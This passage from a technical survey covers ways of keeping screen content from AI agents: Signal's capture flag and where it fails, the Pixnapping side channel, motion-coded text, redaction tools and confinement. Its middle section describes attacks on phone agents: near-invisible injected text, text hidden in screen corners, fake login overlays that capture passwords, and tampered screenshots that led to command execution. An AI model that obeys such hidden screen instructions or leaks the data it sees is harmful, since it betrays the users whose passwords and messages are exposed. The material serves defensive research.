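Whittaker called the remedy incomplete, because an agent might take messages from the device's files without looking at the screen. Notifications are another route, because message previews appear outside Signal's window, where Signal's capture flag doesn't apply. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) cites a finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that Gemini can read notifications once the user turns on the Device Assistance feature. Even setting a timer requires that feature, so the EFF expects that most people have it on.

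Agents from companies other than the operating system's maker can use the accessibility tree. Whittaker named Muse, Meta's agent, and complained that such agents often rely on accessibility settings meant to help people use their apps, which become "a skeleton key". Bot Mutiny had earlier reported on tests by Reuters in which Muse reached the text of Signal messages through permissions on the device. Those tests are the most concrete evidence that blocking screenshots is not enough. Meta told the press that Muse is "private, safe and secure by design".

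The largest gap is on the Mac, where Signal's only advice to users is to add Signal to Excluded Apps, a list in the system settings of apps that Siri may not read. Apple introduced the list on iPhones in October 2026 with iOS 27.2. It replaced scattered controls, according to MacRumors' *Prevent Siri and Search From Accessing Specific iPhone Apps* (2026). Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed it on behalf of the EFF, which had campaigned for such a setting. Once a user excludes Signal, Siri can't answer any questions about what is on the Signal screen.

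Unlike a capture flag, Excluded Apps lets the user keep Siri out of Signal and still take screenshots. But it applies only to Apple's features, so a Mac user who follows Signal's advice restricts Siri but not Gemini. On 19 November, the day before Signal's announcement, Google began giving Gemini the ability to operate Macs, as Keverenge reported.

Android had no such list in November. Gemini's settings offer separate switches for using text from the screen and for using screenshots, but each applies to all apps. Neither switch affects questions the user manually asks about the screen.

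Each of these settings also protects only the device it is set on. If five people share a group chat and one of them has turned the protection off or reads the chat on a Mac, an assistant on that person's device may still capture what the other four write. Encryption has never stopped a careless recipient from showing a message to somebody else, but a recipient may now expose it without knowing.

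### The cost to people with disabilities

Blocking screenshots can interfere with accessibility software, some of which needs the screen's pixels. When Signal first used the flag, jlund warned that screen readers and magnifiers might stop working properly. A magnifier that works by copying pixels may show a flagged window as blank. Most screen readers get their text from the accessibility tree, but some can also use the pixels to recognise text in images that developers have failed to label. A blind user may also want an AI assistant to look at the screen and describe it, which Signal blocks.

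As a compromise, Signal lets each user decide. A person who needs a magnifier can turn screen security off, but this exposes their chats to Recall or a similar program. jlund objected to forcing that trade-off on anyone and blamed Microsoft for not providing a setting that blocks only Recall.

Closing the accessibility tree would do more harm, because a blind person can barely use an app that hides its text from the tree. Since Android 14, developers can instead mark parts of an app as sensitive, so that only services declared as accessibility tools can read or operate them. Google's store rules reserve that declaration for software that helps people with disabilities. An agent that books taxis shouldn't qualify, though one that books them for blind users might. The operating system can't observe what a program is for, so it relies on Google to check the declarations.

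### The demand for an opt-out

Signal wants the companies to give developers an easy, documented way to keep an app's data from AI agents. It would have to cover files, notifications and other connections between programs as well as the screen, without disrupting the app's normal functions. Signal also wants a full technical account of how the agents read and process data. Before Apple introduced its list, the EFF had made a related proposal for a permission that users could grant or refuse for each app, much as they do for location, even if that meant losing some features.

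The EFF's proposal leaves the decision to the phone's owner, while Signal wants the app's developer to be able to decide too. Signal's best argument is that a conversation belongs to several people. One person's consent to an assistant doesn't cover the others, and few people will ask their friends before turning on a convenient feature. A developer's setting could protect everyone in the conversation by default.

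But not every developer would use this power as Signal does. A shop could opt out so that agents can't compare its prices, or a social network could block a rival's assistant and cite privacy as the reason. Signal's present measure avoids much of this problem because the user can override it. A similar opt-out, on by default but removable by the device's owner, would answer most of the objection. If an owner lifted it, though, their friends' messages would still be exposed to screen capture.

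The companies have said little in public. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Apple did not immediately respond and that Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Two days later, TechSpot reported that all three had declined. Whittaker was "cautiously optimistic" because Apple and Google had been talking to Signal. Apple's exclusion list shows that at least one company is willing to give users finer control. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) called Signal's block a useful new barrier.

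Google publicly defends its assistant by describing how it protects data after capture. *Android’s Agentic Future* lists several technologies for this, including Private AI Compute, which handles requests in a sealed-off part of Google's servers. Apple has a similar system, Private Cloud Compute. These measures may well keep a captured message from the companies' own staff. Whittaker replies that they still let the provider decide how much privacy there is. An app still has no say in whether an assistant collects its messages.

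### Agents with special permissions

A capture flag is a request that the operating system carries out, so the company that writes the system decides which programs the flag applies to and can exempt its own programs.

Google documents an exemption from Android's block on screen capture. Software can create a virtual display, an image of a screen that exists only in memory, and Android normally leaves protected windows off it. A program with a particular permission can have them included. Google reserves this permission for system components, so an assistant built into the system by the phone's maker could obtain it, but an app from the store can't.

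Phone makers give assistants permissions that ordinary apps lack. In December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant operated other apps for the user with a system permission that lets a program send touches to any window, which ZTE could grant because it made the phone. An ordinary Android app can do something similar only as an accessibility service, which the user has to turn on.

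The apps' owners could also refuse logins. After some users reported trouble logging in to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate it. Days later ByteDance also restricted the assistant in banking and payment apps. A bank can refuse a login without the phone maker's help because the account is on the bank's own servers. That puts it in a stronger position than Signal, whose messages are already on the phone. But refusing a login locks out the customer along with the agent, and it works only if the bank can tell the two apart.

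Signal doesn't accuse Apple, Google or Microsoft of ignoring its flags. It relies on their assistants to respect them, and Microsoft has promised that Recall will. But an app can't confirm from inside the system that nothing else received the full image. If a later update exempted an assistant from the flags, Signal might find out only through another forensic investigation. The opt-out that Signal wants would depend on the same companies, but it would be a clearer request and cover more routes, and a company would be more accountable if it broke a documented promise.

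A business that runs an agent on its own computers has more control than Signal does. It chooses both the agent and the operating system and can refuse any software with special permissions, so it can reasonably expect a flag that blocks capture to work. It might use one to keep an employee's messages out of the agent's screenshots while the agent fills in a form in another window. The flag can't hide the form itself, because the agent has to see it. The flag also blocks only captures made through that operating system, so a camera can still record the messages, as can the host computer if the operating system runs in a virtual machine.

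## Capture from outside the operating system and displays that only people can read

An observer outside the operating system captures the picture that the compositor has already prepared for the monitor, without requesting a screenshot. That picture includes every window the user can see, even those flagged to block capture.

### Hosts, cables and cameras

An operating system in a virtual machine sends its picture to a graphics card that the host, meaning the real computer and the program that runs the virtual machine, imitates in its own memory. The host has to read that memory to show the virtual screen to anyone, and it can save the picture just as easily. Windows inside the virtual machine treats the imitation card as the connection to the monitor, so the picture includes even a chat window that is allowed to appear only on the monitor. Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's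 memory against its host, but the picture still has to leave the encrypted area to reach the imitation card. An app can look for signs of a virtual machine and refuse to run there, as some games and banking apps do, but it can't find out whether the host is saving the picture.

Remote-desktop software lets someone use one computer from another. The distant computer prepares the picture, so its operating system may still leave out a flagged window. But the picture it sends becomes an ordinary image on the receiving computer, where the flag no longer applies. Azure Virtual Desktop, Microsoft's remote-desktop service for businesses, has a setting that blocks connections from client programs that can't prevent capture on the receiving computer. Even then, if the receiving computer is itself virtual, its host can still copy the screen.

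A capture device plugs into a computer's video output, identifies itself as a monitor and passes the picture to a second computer. If a small USB device also identifies itself to the first computer as a keyboard and mouse, an agent on the second computer can operate the first without any extra software on it. A defence like Signal's on Android, which starts when the app detects an assistant, would not start, because the first computer detects only a new monitor, keyboard and mouse.

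A camera can capture a screen without a cable. Text that a person can read from a desk is usually large enough for a good camera to read, and sometimes the camera doesn't have to face the screen. *PlaceRaider* (2012), a study of how malware could use a phone's camera to steal what is visible in a room, cites 2008 research on reading monitors "around the corner" from their reflections.

Hardware-encrypted video stops some of these observers, but not a camera pointed at the screen. If a film requires HDCP, which encrypts the signal on the video cable, a capture device without valid keys gets no usable picture. Some inexpensive splitters defeat this by decrypting the signal as a television would and passing it on unencrypted. The host of a virtual machine may not get the film either, because the strictest licences require a real graphics chip to decrypt it. Without one, the film service usually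 refuses to play the film or sends a lower resolution, which the host can copy. Remote-desktop programs often show a black area instead of the film for similar reasons.

Video players request this encryption, but a bank's website or a company's customer database normally doesn't, so a capture device receives their contents unencrypted. All of these observers need control of the machine, its connections or the room. A company can deny that control to strangers, but the maker of a messaging app can't deny it to the user.

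### Pixnapping

Barriers between apps inside an operating system can also leak information. In 2025, researchers showed that an Android app with no permissions could work out what another app was displaying, using an attack they called Pixnapping. One of the researchers, Riccardo Paccagnella of Carnegie Mellon University, compared it to letting every app take screenshots of other apps without permission, ITPro reported.

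The attacking app gets the other app onto the screen, applies a graphical effect such as a blur over it, and measures how long the phone takes to draw the result. That time depends slightly on the colours underneath, partly because graphics chips compress picture data and some patterns compress better than others. The same group had described this in *GPU.zip*, which found such compression in nearly all modern graphics chips. By repeating the measurement across the screen, the app can reconstruct the picture pixel by pixel without ever receiving an image. Security researchers call such a leak a side channel, because the information escapes through a by-product of normal operation. Android can refuse a request for a screenshot, but the app doesn't make one. Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability* describes the attack as getting past all of Android's protective layers.

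Earlier versions worked in web browsers. According to InfoQ (2025), researchers first stole pixels this way in 2013, by embedding one website in another, and browsers later restricted the embedding. *Hot Pixels* (2023) took about eight seconds per pixel to recover a picture of the Chrome logo on some machines. Pixnapping extended the method to phone apps, where it can steal secrets that exist only on the phone, such as two-factor login codes.

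These codes typically change every 30 seconds, so an attacker has to be quick. The researchers tried to steal 100 six-digit codes from Google Authenticator on each of several Pixel phones. *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones* quotes their results:

| Phone | Complete codes recovered | Average time per code |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 6 | 73% | 14.3 seconds |
| Pixel 7 | 53% | 25.8 seconds |
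| Pixel 8 | 29% | 24.9 seconds |
| Pixel 9 | 53% | 25.3 seconds |

On a Samsung Galaxy S25, the measurements were too noisy to recover a code within 30 seconds. The attack therefore suits short secrets in a known position on the screen. Recovering a long conversation would take far more time.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google rated its severity as high, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48561* (2025) gives it a medium score of 5.5 out of 10 and lists Android 13 to 16 as affected. Google's first patch, in September, restricted some of the functions the attack used, but the researchers got around it by changing the timing. Google then promised a second patch for December and said it had seen no sign of real attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025). App developers had no known defence of their own, and InfoQ reported that the makers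 of graphics chips had never fixed the compression leak.

An agent that can only look at screenshots and click couldn't carry out such an attack, because the attack needs a program that measures very short times. An agent that can also write and run programs might be able to, in which case blanking a window in its screenshots wouldn't be enough to hide the contents from it.

### Text that exists only in motion

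Another way to keep information from an agent is to display it in a form that only people can read. The most promising version relies on motion. Random black and white dots fill the screen, and those inside each letter drift up while the rest drift down. People group dots that move together, so they see the letters immediately, but only while the dots are moving.

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues used this effect in SpookyBench, a test of 451 short videos that they introduced in *Time Blindness* (2025). For videos of words, they generated two random patterns, *A* for the letters and *B* for the background. The pixel at position (x, y) in frame *t* is

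F(x, y, t) = A(x, y + vt) inside the letters

F(x, y, t) = B(x, y − vt) outside them

where *v* is the speed and the patterns wrap round at the edge of the picture. If both patterns are equally random, a single frame looks the same whatever the letters say. An agent that receives one screenshot can't read the word however good its vision is, because the screenshot doesn't contain it.

Six people identified the contents of the videos with about 98% accuracy. Every model, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0% despite receiving many frames of each video. Training two models on 400 of the videos didn't help. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that such models extract shapes from individual frames first and have no good way to find a shape that exists only in the change between frames.

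Three people also watched slowed-down versions of the videos. Their accuracy was 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and 12.8% at 5. At one frame per second, they couldn't read anything either, so an agent that takes a screenshot every few seconds would fail even with human vision.

The models could read much of the text once simple processing turned its motion into a visible outline. The researchers used an optical-flow method from 2003, which estimates how each part of a picture moves, and drew the edges between differently moving areas onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%, and that of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, rose to 51.5%. The method helped little with videos of moving scenes, where neither model scored above 4%.

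Two frames can be enough in principle. Take two consecutive frames and shift the first by the distance *v*. Inside a letter, the dots now match exactly, because both frames show the same part of pattern *A*:

F(x, y, t + 1) = F(x, y + v, t)

Outside the letters, the two frames show different parts of pattern *B*, so with equal numbers of black and white dots each pixel matches half the time. The chance that a background patch of 5 by 5 independent pixels matches completely is 1 in 2²⁵, or about one in 34 million. A program that doesn't know the speed can try each possible shift until large areas match, and then print the matching areas in black. More complex motion makes the search longer, but it must be regular enough for a person to follow, and software can look for the same regularity.

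Older attempts at screenshot-proof pictures had a similar weakness. *Screenshot-proof images via temporal dithering* (2012) alternated rapidly between altered versions of a picture so that the eye would blend them, but a commenter pointed out that a long camera exposure would blend them too. *The text disappears when you screenshot it*, by zikero, presented text that no single screenshot could capture, but a reader revealed it by overlaying two screenshots.

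### Whether newer models can read it

Models from early 2026 still couldn't read moving dots by sight. For *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 600 motion puzzles as a possible CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from programs. Each puzzle was a three-second video with six possible answers, so guessing would score 16.7%. People scored 99.6%. Agents built on ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 13.8% to 16.8% with the browser tool Browser Use. GPT-5.4 scored 20.8% with its own computer-use system.

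The researchers removed the moving background to check whether the agents were failing for some other reason, such as trouble with the web page. Most of the models then read the four-character texts almost perfectly. When the researchers restored the full puzzles and gave the models ten frames per second directly, without a browser, the best score was still only 20.9%. So having the frames was not enough when the models had to compare them visually.

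An agent that can run code can sometimes read a display meant only for people by analyzing its frames. In July 2026 the designer Eric Lu published Ghost Font, a web page that turns any short message into drifting dots and adds a faint decoy message to mislead software. Lu reported that neither Claude Fable nor GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could decipher it, according to Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*. But when the Portuguese technology site Pplware hid its own name in an animation, an agent extracted the frames, processed them and read the word PPLWARE, as the site's article *Ghost Font* describes. Other users reported that GPT-5.6 and Fable had written their own motion-analysis code when given a video and a simple request to read it. In some of the claimed successes, the model had found only the decoy.

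As of late 2026, motion-coded text still defeats an agent that takes occasional screenshots and can't process them, but it doesn't reliably defeat a current agent that has a recording and can run code. An app can't control which kind of agent it faces, because the harness determines how often the screen is captured and which tools the agent has. A developer whose agent often encountered such text could add a short burst of screenshots and a decoder to the harness.

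The protection might still be useful in a CAPTCHA, which only has to delay a program for a few seconds. It is less suited to secrets, because an attacker can keep a recording and decode it later with better software. According to Popular Science, Ghost Font works only for very short messages, tires the eyes quickly and is probably useless to people with visual disabilities. Putting the words in the accessibility tree would help blind users, but agents can read the tree too.

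A screenshot of a still image contains everything a person can read in it, so a still image can't hide text from an agent by leaving information out of the screenshot. Lu's company, Mixfont, tried using still images with Decoy Font. Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026) describes how the font combines sharp outlines of one message with soft shading that spells another. People read the shading more easily from a distance, when the outlines blur. In a forum thread titled *Decoy Font*, one user found that GPT-5.6 read the hidden message after a hint that there was a second text, while Gemini read part of it and Claude none. Another user posted an answer in which GPT-5.6 gave both messages and named the font. Blurring or shrinking the image would also bring out the shading, and most harnesses already shrink screenshots.

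### Screen content that agents read and people miss

It is much easier to make text that an agent can read and a person can't than the reverse. A screenshot records the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees the pixels on a monitor, in whatever light the room has. Black text at 2% opacity on a white background lowers each colour value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Few people would notice the difference, but it is easy to detect in the pixel values.

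Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested what an attacker could do with this on Android. They chose five open-source frameworks for phone agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. In each, the agent runs on a PC and controls the phone through a debugging connection meant for app developers. Android still takes the screenshots, so it can leave out protected windows. The researchers assumed the user had installed a malicious app on the phone and tried seven attacks, normally 20 times each.

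Three of the attacks changed what the agent saw.

- The app drew nearly transparent text over the whole screen. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time, even at 2% opacity. The weakest of the six models tested, a small one made for phones, read it 18 times out of 20. Citing earlier research, the researchers put the limit of human perception at roughly 5%.
- The app placed text in the rounded corners of the display. Screenshots are rectangular, so they include pixels that the glass doesn't show. On a Pixel 4, the hidden strip is nearly 80 pixels wide close to the top edge. All five agents read the text.
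- The app covered WeChat with a copy of its login page as soon as the agent opened it. Every agent typed the user's password into the copy in every trial.

The other four attacks exploited the connection between phone and PC. One altered screenshots, which four of the five frameworks saved to shared storage before the PC collected them, giving the malicious app up to half a second to change each file. The change could be invisible. By altering only colour and not brightness, the researchers hid a WeChat icon in an image that looked plain white, and a model still recognised it. Two more attacks intercepted text that the agent typed, one on all five frameworks and the other on three. The last, which worked on four, made the PC run an attacker's command. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks.

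In one demonstration, the researchers combined several of these weaknesses against AppAgent. An instruction to wait, written in nearly invisible text, gave the app more time to tamper with the agent's next screenshot. The altered screenshot then led the agent to type a string that the PC controlling it executed, even though the app itself was confined to the phone.

The test of transparent text measured only whether a model could read a harmless sentence. Obeying a hidden instruction is a separate problem, called prompt injection, which newer models are better at resisting. The five frameworks are research projects, and assistants built into a phone use different connections. Apple's iOS doesn't let apps draw over each other in this way. But the difference between a screenshot and what a person sees applies much more widely, so a company can't rely on an employee watching the agent's screen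 to notice every instruction the agent receives.

Some repairs are simple. A framework can stream screenshots directly to the PC, as MobA already does, so that no other app can alter them on the way. It can also black out the corners of each image and raise the contrast, which may make faint text visible or wash it out. Asking the user to approve risky actions helps less if the agent decides which actions are risky, because an altered screen can make a payment look routine. Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend judging risk by the action itself.

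## Hiding sensitive content before the agent sees the screen

A capture flag hides a whole window, including anything in it that the agent needs. Redaction, which means removing or covering sensitive content before a screenshot reaches the model, can hide one row in a list of messages and leave the rest readable. Redaction software has to work out what is on the screen and which parts the task requires.

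### From the screenshot to the model

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to send a beach photo to Bob. On the way, the agent passes other people's messages and a gallery of family pictures. A redactor would handle each screen in five steps:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and gives it to the redactor.
2. The redactor finds the elements on the screen. It reads text with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into characters, and locates icons and photos with an image detector.
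3. It classifies each element, for example as a name, a private photo or a button.
4. It judges whether the task needs that element.
5. It covers or replaces what the agent shouldn't see and sends the altered image to the model.

*Minim* (2026) gives a compact rule for the decision. A trained model gives each element *i* a score sᵢ for how sensitive it is and a score nᵢ for how necessary it is to the task. With thresholds τₛ and τₙ, the software then

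- removes the element if nᵢ < τₙ
- replaces it with a placeholder if nᵢ ≥ τₙ and sᵢ ≥ τₛ
- keeps it if nᵢ ≥ τₙ and sᵢ < τₛ

*Minim* applies the rule to entries in the accessibility tree, but the rule would also work for regions of a screenshot. It removes anything the task doesn't need, even if it is harmless. If a button's score is too low, the agent can't find it.

### Where the redactor has to run

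A user who wants to keep unredacted screenshots from the model's developer needs a redactor on their own device, because one on the developer's servers would receive the full image first. The judgement about the task must also be made on the device because, as Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAPED*, a request to send a photo to a named person already contains private information.

Some products can't use a redactor that runs on the user's device. OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, runs on a remote computer, so the pages never pass through the user's device on their way to the model. A company that trusts the developer and worries only about prompt injection can redact the image anywhere before the model receives it.

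The redactor also has to cover every route from the screen to the model. OpenAI's developer guide recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write code that operates the interface, and this code can take its own screenshots. The code could also return the words on a page as text, which an image-only redactor would miss.

### CAPED

Shen and colleagues built CAPED to run on a phone between the screen and a remote agent. Before the task starts, a small language model turns the user's request into a list of what the agent may need. Each entry specifies an app, a subject and a type, such as a person or an item. CAPED also replaces names in the request with placeholders.

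For each screenshot, CAPED chooses what to cover by default based on which app is open. It shows everything in settings and tools. In galleries, maps and file lists it leaves text visible but covers images, and in messages, contacts and health apps it covers both. It then uncovers whatever matches the list. Text matches if it mentions the requested subject or is close to it in meaning. An image matches if a vision model finds that it shows the subject or is a navigation control.

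To measure leakage, the researchers planted private facts in the apps for 28 tasks and ran each task under five methods. GPT-5.4 then played the attacker, searching all the screenshots from a run for the planted facts. Each fact had a weight *w* from 1 to 3, with health, financial and legal facts counting most. The leakage rate for a run is

Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where λᵢ is 1 if the attacker found fact *i* and 0 if not, and the sums leave out facts that the task required. The averages include only runs in which the agent fully completed the task, so a method couldn't score well by making the agent fail before it reached anything private.

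| Method | Tasks completed, of 28 | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24 | 0.766 |
| Replacing names and other text only | 24 | 0.752 |
| CAPED | 25 | 0.268 |
| CAPED without checks on individual elements | 21 | 0.124 |
| CAPED without the list of task needs | 9 | 0.028 |

Replacing text barely reduced leakage, because the photos and shopping recommendations revealed the same facts. The last row has the lowest leakage, but an agent that completes only nine of 28 tasks is of little use. The results were weakest in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, where leakage fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. Those apps place wanted and unwanted items close together. For example, a filename that reveals an illness may be the only way to select the file.

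With CAPED, the open model GUI-Owl-7B completed 64 of the 116 phone tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard benchmark, down from 77 without it. The agent failed 19 tasks it had completed without protection and completed six it had failed. Shen and colleagues attributed seven of the 19 failures to CAPED. In those cases, the altered picture usually led the agent to take a different path or run out of steps; CAPED seldom covered a button the agent needed. The other 12 failures came from faults in the test environment or disappeared in reruns under more favourable conditions.

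A stricter version would probably cause the agent to fail more tasks, because CAPED treats unfamiliar apps as public and leaves them uncovered, and many AndroidWorld screens fell into this category. CAPED also slowed the agent, adding about 2.3 seconds to each step of roughly 11 seconds. The researchers measured this on their own computers and haven't yet tested CAPED on a phone.

### How well redactors find secrets

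Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, tested redaction for a developer who shares a screen with an AI assistant to fix a fault. They wrote eight screen templates:

- a terminal listing a program's settings
- an editor with a file of passwords and keys
- a log from an automated software build
- a customer record in a support console
- a chat notification over a running test
- a listing of secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers
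- a private key file
- a data notebook with a table of customers

The PerceptFence evaluation used 480 test screens, made by filling each template with five sets of invented values and rendering it in twelve conditions. The conditions combined dark and light themes, three text sizes, and images with and without the compression typical of video calls. The OCR program Tesseract read each screen, and PerceptFence searched the text for patterns such as the format of an access key.

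PerceptFence removed 889 of 968 planted values, or 91.8%. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal information, removed 58.1%, and gitleaks, a scanner for credentials, removed 17.9%. Presidio and gitleaks each do better on the kind of data they were built to find. Presidio caught 73% of people's names, compared with 49% for PerceptFence, because a name in ordinary text has no fixed pattern.

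On three templates the researchers set aside while writing the rules, PerceptFence removed 97.4% of the sensitive values but kept only 76.3% of the text the developer needed. It deleted the name of one Kubernetes secret in all 50 places and a server's address in all 45. An assistant asked about that server couldn't tell which server the developer meant.

The detection rate excludes another 592 planted values that Tesseract garbled too badly to recover. A vision-language model might still read some of them, but a redactor that relies on OCR can easily miss text that the OCR misreads. Some of the private keys went undetected because Tesseract read the hyphens around their headings as long dashes. The screens were also artificial, and the people who wrote them also wrote the rules.

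Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a key appears on ten screens and the redactor misses it 8.2% of the time, independently on each, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.918¹⁰ ≈ 57%

In practice, the misses would often have the same cause on every screen, so the real figure would lie somewhere between 8% and 57%.

Larger models aren't an easy replacement for such tools, according to Beaumont (2026), in *ScreenLeak*. The benchmark comes from screenpipe, a company that sells screen-recording software and so has an interest in making recordings safe to share. Beaumont measured how often each system found every piece of personal information:

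| System | In short texts from a desktop | In screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.8% | 2.1% |
| Google Cloud DLP, a commercial redaction service | 37.7% | 2.6% |
| Presidio | 35.4% | 0.5% |
| Screenpipe's small image detector | Not applicable | 95.3% |

The large models could read the information in a screenshot but couldn't draw a tight enough box around it. A box counted only if its overlap with the correct box was at least 30% of the total area the two covered together. The small detector did far better, but it had trained on screens from the same generator as the test screens. Beaumont expects its lead to be smaller on real screenshots.

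Since the models recognise personal information so well in text, a developer might show them everything and ask them not to repeat personal details. Beaumont tested whether they leave such details out without being asked. The models summarised what they had found after each of 25 recorded tasks, which contained four personal details each. GPT-5.5 repeated none of the details in 64% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 in 36% and Gemini in 20%. They often repeated names but never API keys. The test shows that models don't reliably leave out a detail just because it is personal, though it probably overstates the harm, because a user who asks for a summary may want the names in it.

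### Booking a flight

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on a free day next week. The agent opens the user's calendar and an airline's website. A bank alert appears in the corner of the screen, and a scan of the user's passport is open in another window.

| On the screen | What the task needs | What the redactor can send | What the agent could still infer |
|---|---|---|---|
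| Calendar | The free days | Grey blocks without titles or names | An hour blocked every Tuesday suggests a regular appointment, perhaps with a doctor |
| Bank alert | Usually nothing | A blank area | A visible logo shows which bank the user has |
| Passport number | The number in the airline's form | A placeholder | The issuing country, if visible, suggests the user's nationality |

Each of these choices can go wrong. An agent that sees only grey blocks can't tell a tentative lunch from a court hearing, so it may reject the best day. The alert might contain a code the bank requires to approve the payment. The redactor also has to catch the passport number if the airline's confirmation page shows it again. No redactor can hide the dates and the destination, which reveal when the user will be away from home.

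In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model can learn about people from screenshots. They inserted the details of 50 invented people into screenshots of agents using 16 phone apps. The best models extracted up to 82.5% of the details on display. They also combined clues such as app icons and notifications to infer facts about a person that no single screen stated, with about 70% success. Covering sensitive areas that the task didn't need reduced this profiling by up to 58% and lowered the agent's performance by about 8%.

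Redacting each screen separately can't fully prevent inferences that combine information from several screens. CAPED, for example, keeps no record of what earlier screens revealed, so a username that appears on two screens can link facts that would be harmless on their own.

### Secrets that the agent can use without seeing

An agent can enter a user's passport number in an airline's form without seeing the number. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) replaces each private value with a reference and keeps the real value on the user's device. When the model returns a command to type the reference, the device substitutes the value. The model can also refer to part of an address. If ADDR#2 stands for an address in New York, the model can write ADDR#2.CITY, and the device types "New York".

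Earlier systems could match only exact repeats of a value, so they failed to recognize an address that a later screen abbreviated or split across two lines. In two series of 30 Android tasks that required such references, PrivacyGuard raised the number completed from 8 to 17 in one series and from 7 to 20 in the other. It also leaked 34% to 83% less than the closest earlier system. But the references still reveal what type of information is hidden and when two screens concern the same person.

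*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) describes an alternative in which the software replaces private values that the task needs with realistic fake ones. The screen then looks normal to the agent, but if the software failed to swap a value back, the airline would receive a false passport number.

References hide a value from the model but don't control where the value goes. If a prompt injection made the agent type the passport reference into an attacker's form, the device could fill in the real number. Yuan and Li leave decisions about which destinations are allowed to the agent's other software.

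Password managers already restrict the destination by filling a login only on the website it belongs to. 1Password for Claude, launched in July (MacRumors, 2026), applies this to Anthropic's agent. When Claude reaches a login page, it requests access from 1Password, and the user approves or refuses in a separate prompt. According to 1Password's security documentation, after approval the agent stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission worked. If the submission failed, 1Password clears the form before the agent resumes reading. Claude receives the username and the login result, but not the password or one-time code.

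The website's own scripts can still read the password while it is in the form. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which the password manager fills the form with a random placeholder. It swaps in the real password only in the outgoing request, and only if the request is going to the right site. The page never contains the password, so neither the agent nor a malicious script can find it there.

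Users can also log in themselves. In the now discontinued ChatGPT agent, the user took control of the browser, and the system captured no screenshots until they handed it back, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page. Its successor has a sign-in form. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that the form sends the username and password straight to the remote browser and that the model doesn't see them. The credentials still reach a computer that OpenAI runs, whereas 1Password's design keeps them off Anthropic's systems.

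These methods suit passwords better than passport numbers. 1Password for Claude supports only logins and one-time codes, not credit cards or identity details, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. If the user types the passport number instead, it stays readable in the form, whereas a password appears as dots. The user would have to submit the page before handing control back, or the next screenshot would include the number.

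Even when the password is hidden, the agent sees whatever the website displays after login, and OpenAI's cloud browser stays logged in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. Notebookcheck pointed this out when OpenAI introduced the form in August 2026. 1Password lists the agent's actions inside a logged-in account among the risks it accepts.

### Is withholding the only reliable barrier?

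An agent can't reveal a secret it has never received, however capable it is and whoever is steering it. Let *S* be the secret, *X* everything the agent receives and *A* its actions. If the agent can learn about *S* only through *X*, information theory guarantees that

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; X)

where *I* is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If *X* contains no information about *S*, the actions can't contain any either. No instruction to the model offers such a guarantee, and rules that restrict data after the agent has seen it have to work for every possible action.

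But the guarantee depends on *X* not containing the secret, and automatic redaction doesn't ensure that. A leakage rate of 0.268 is much lower than 0.766, but it would be poor protection against someone who needs only one secret. Redaction is better at reducing how much private information a developer collects in ordinary use.

Hiding sensitive content is much more reliable when no software has to recognise it first. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation, and suggests a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. OpenAI similarly tells developers to use a fresh profile and keep credentials out of page text and screenshots. An agent in such a profile can't see the user's bank balance or pay a bill from that account, because the browser isn't logged in to the bank.

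How much hiding information interferes with the agent's task therefore depends on what the agent does with that information. Hiding a password barely interferes, because the agent only needs the login to succeed. If an agent answers customer complaints, the company can hide the card numbers in them, but the agent still has to read the complaints themselves.

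## How displayed information leaves through an agent's actions

An agent that has read a customer's complaint can reveal its contents through any action that somebody else can observe. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this danger for a customer who gives data to a program that belongs to someone else. The customer can point to wrong results if the program does its job badly, but will generally see no sign that it has passed the data to its owner.

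Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A confined program can't transmit information to any program except its caller. When a company runs an agent over its customer records, the company is the caller and the agent is the program to confine. A prompt injection can make the agent follow an outsider's instructions, so a leak can occur even if the agent's developer is honest.

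Lampson divided the possible routes into three categories:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, either at once or later. A temporary file is enough if the outsider checks for it before the program deletes it.
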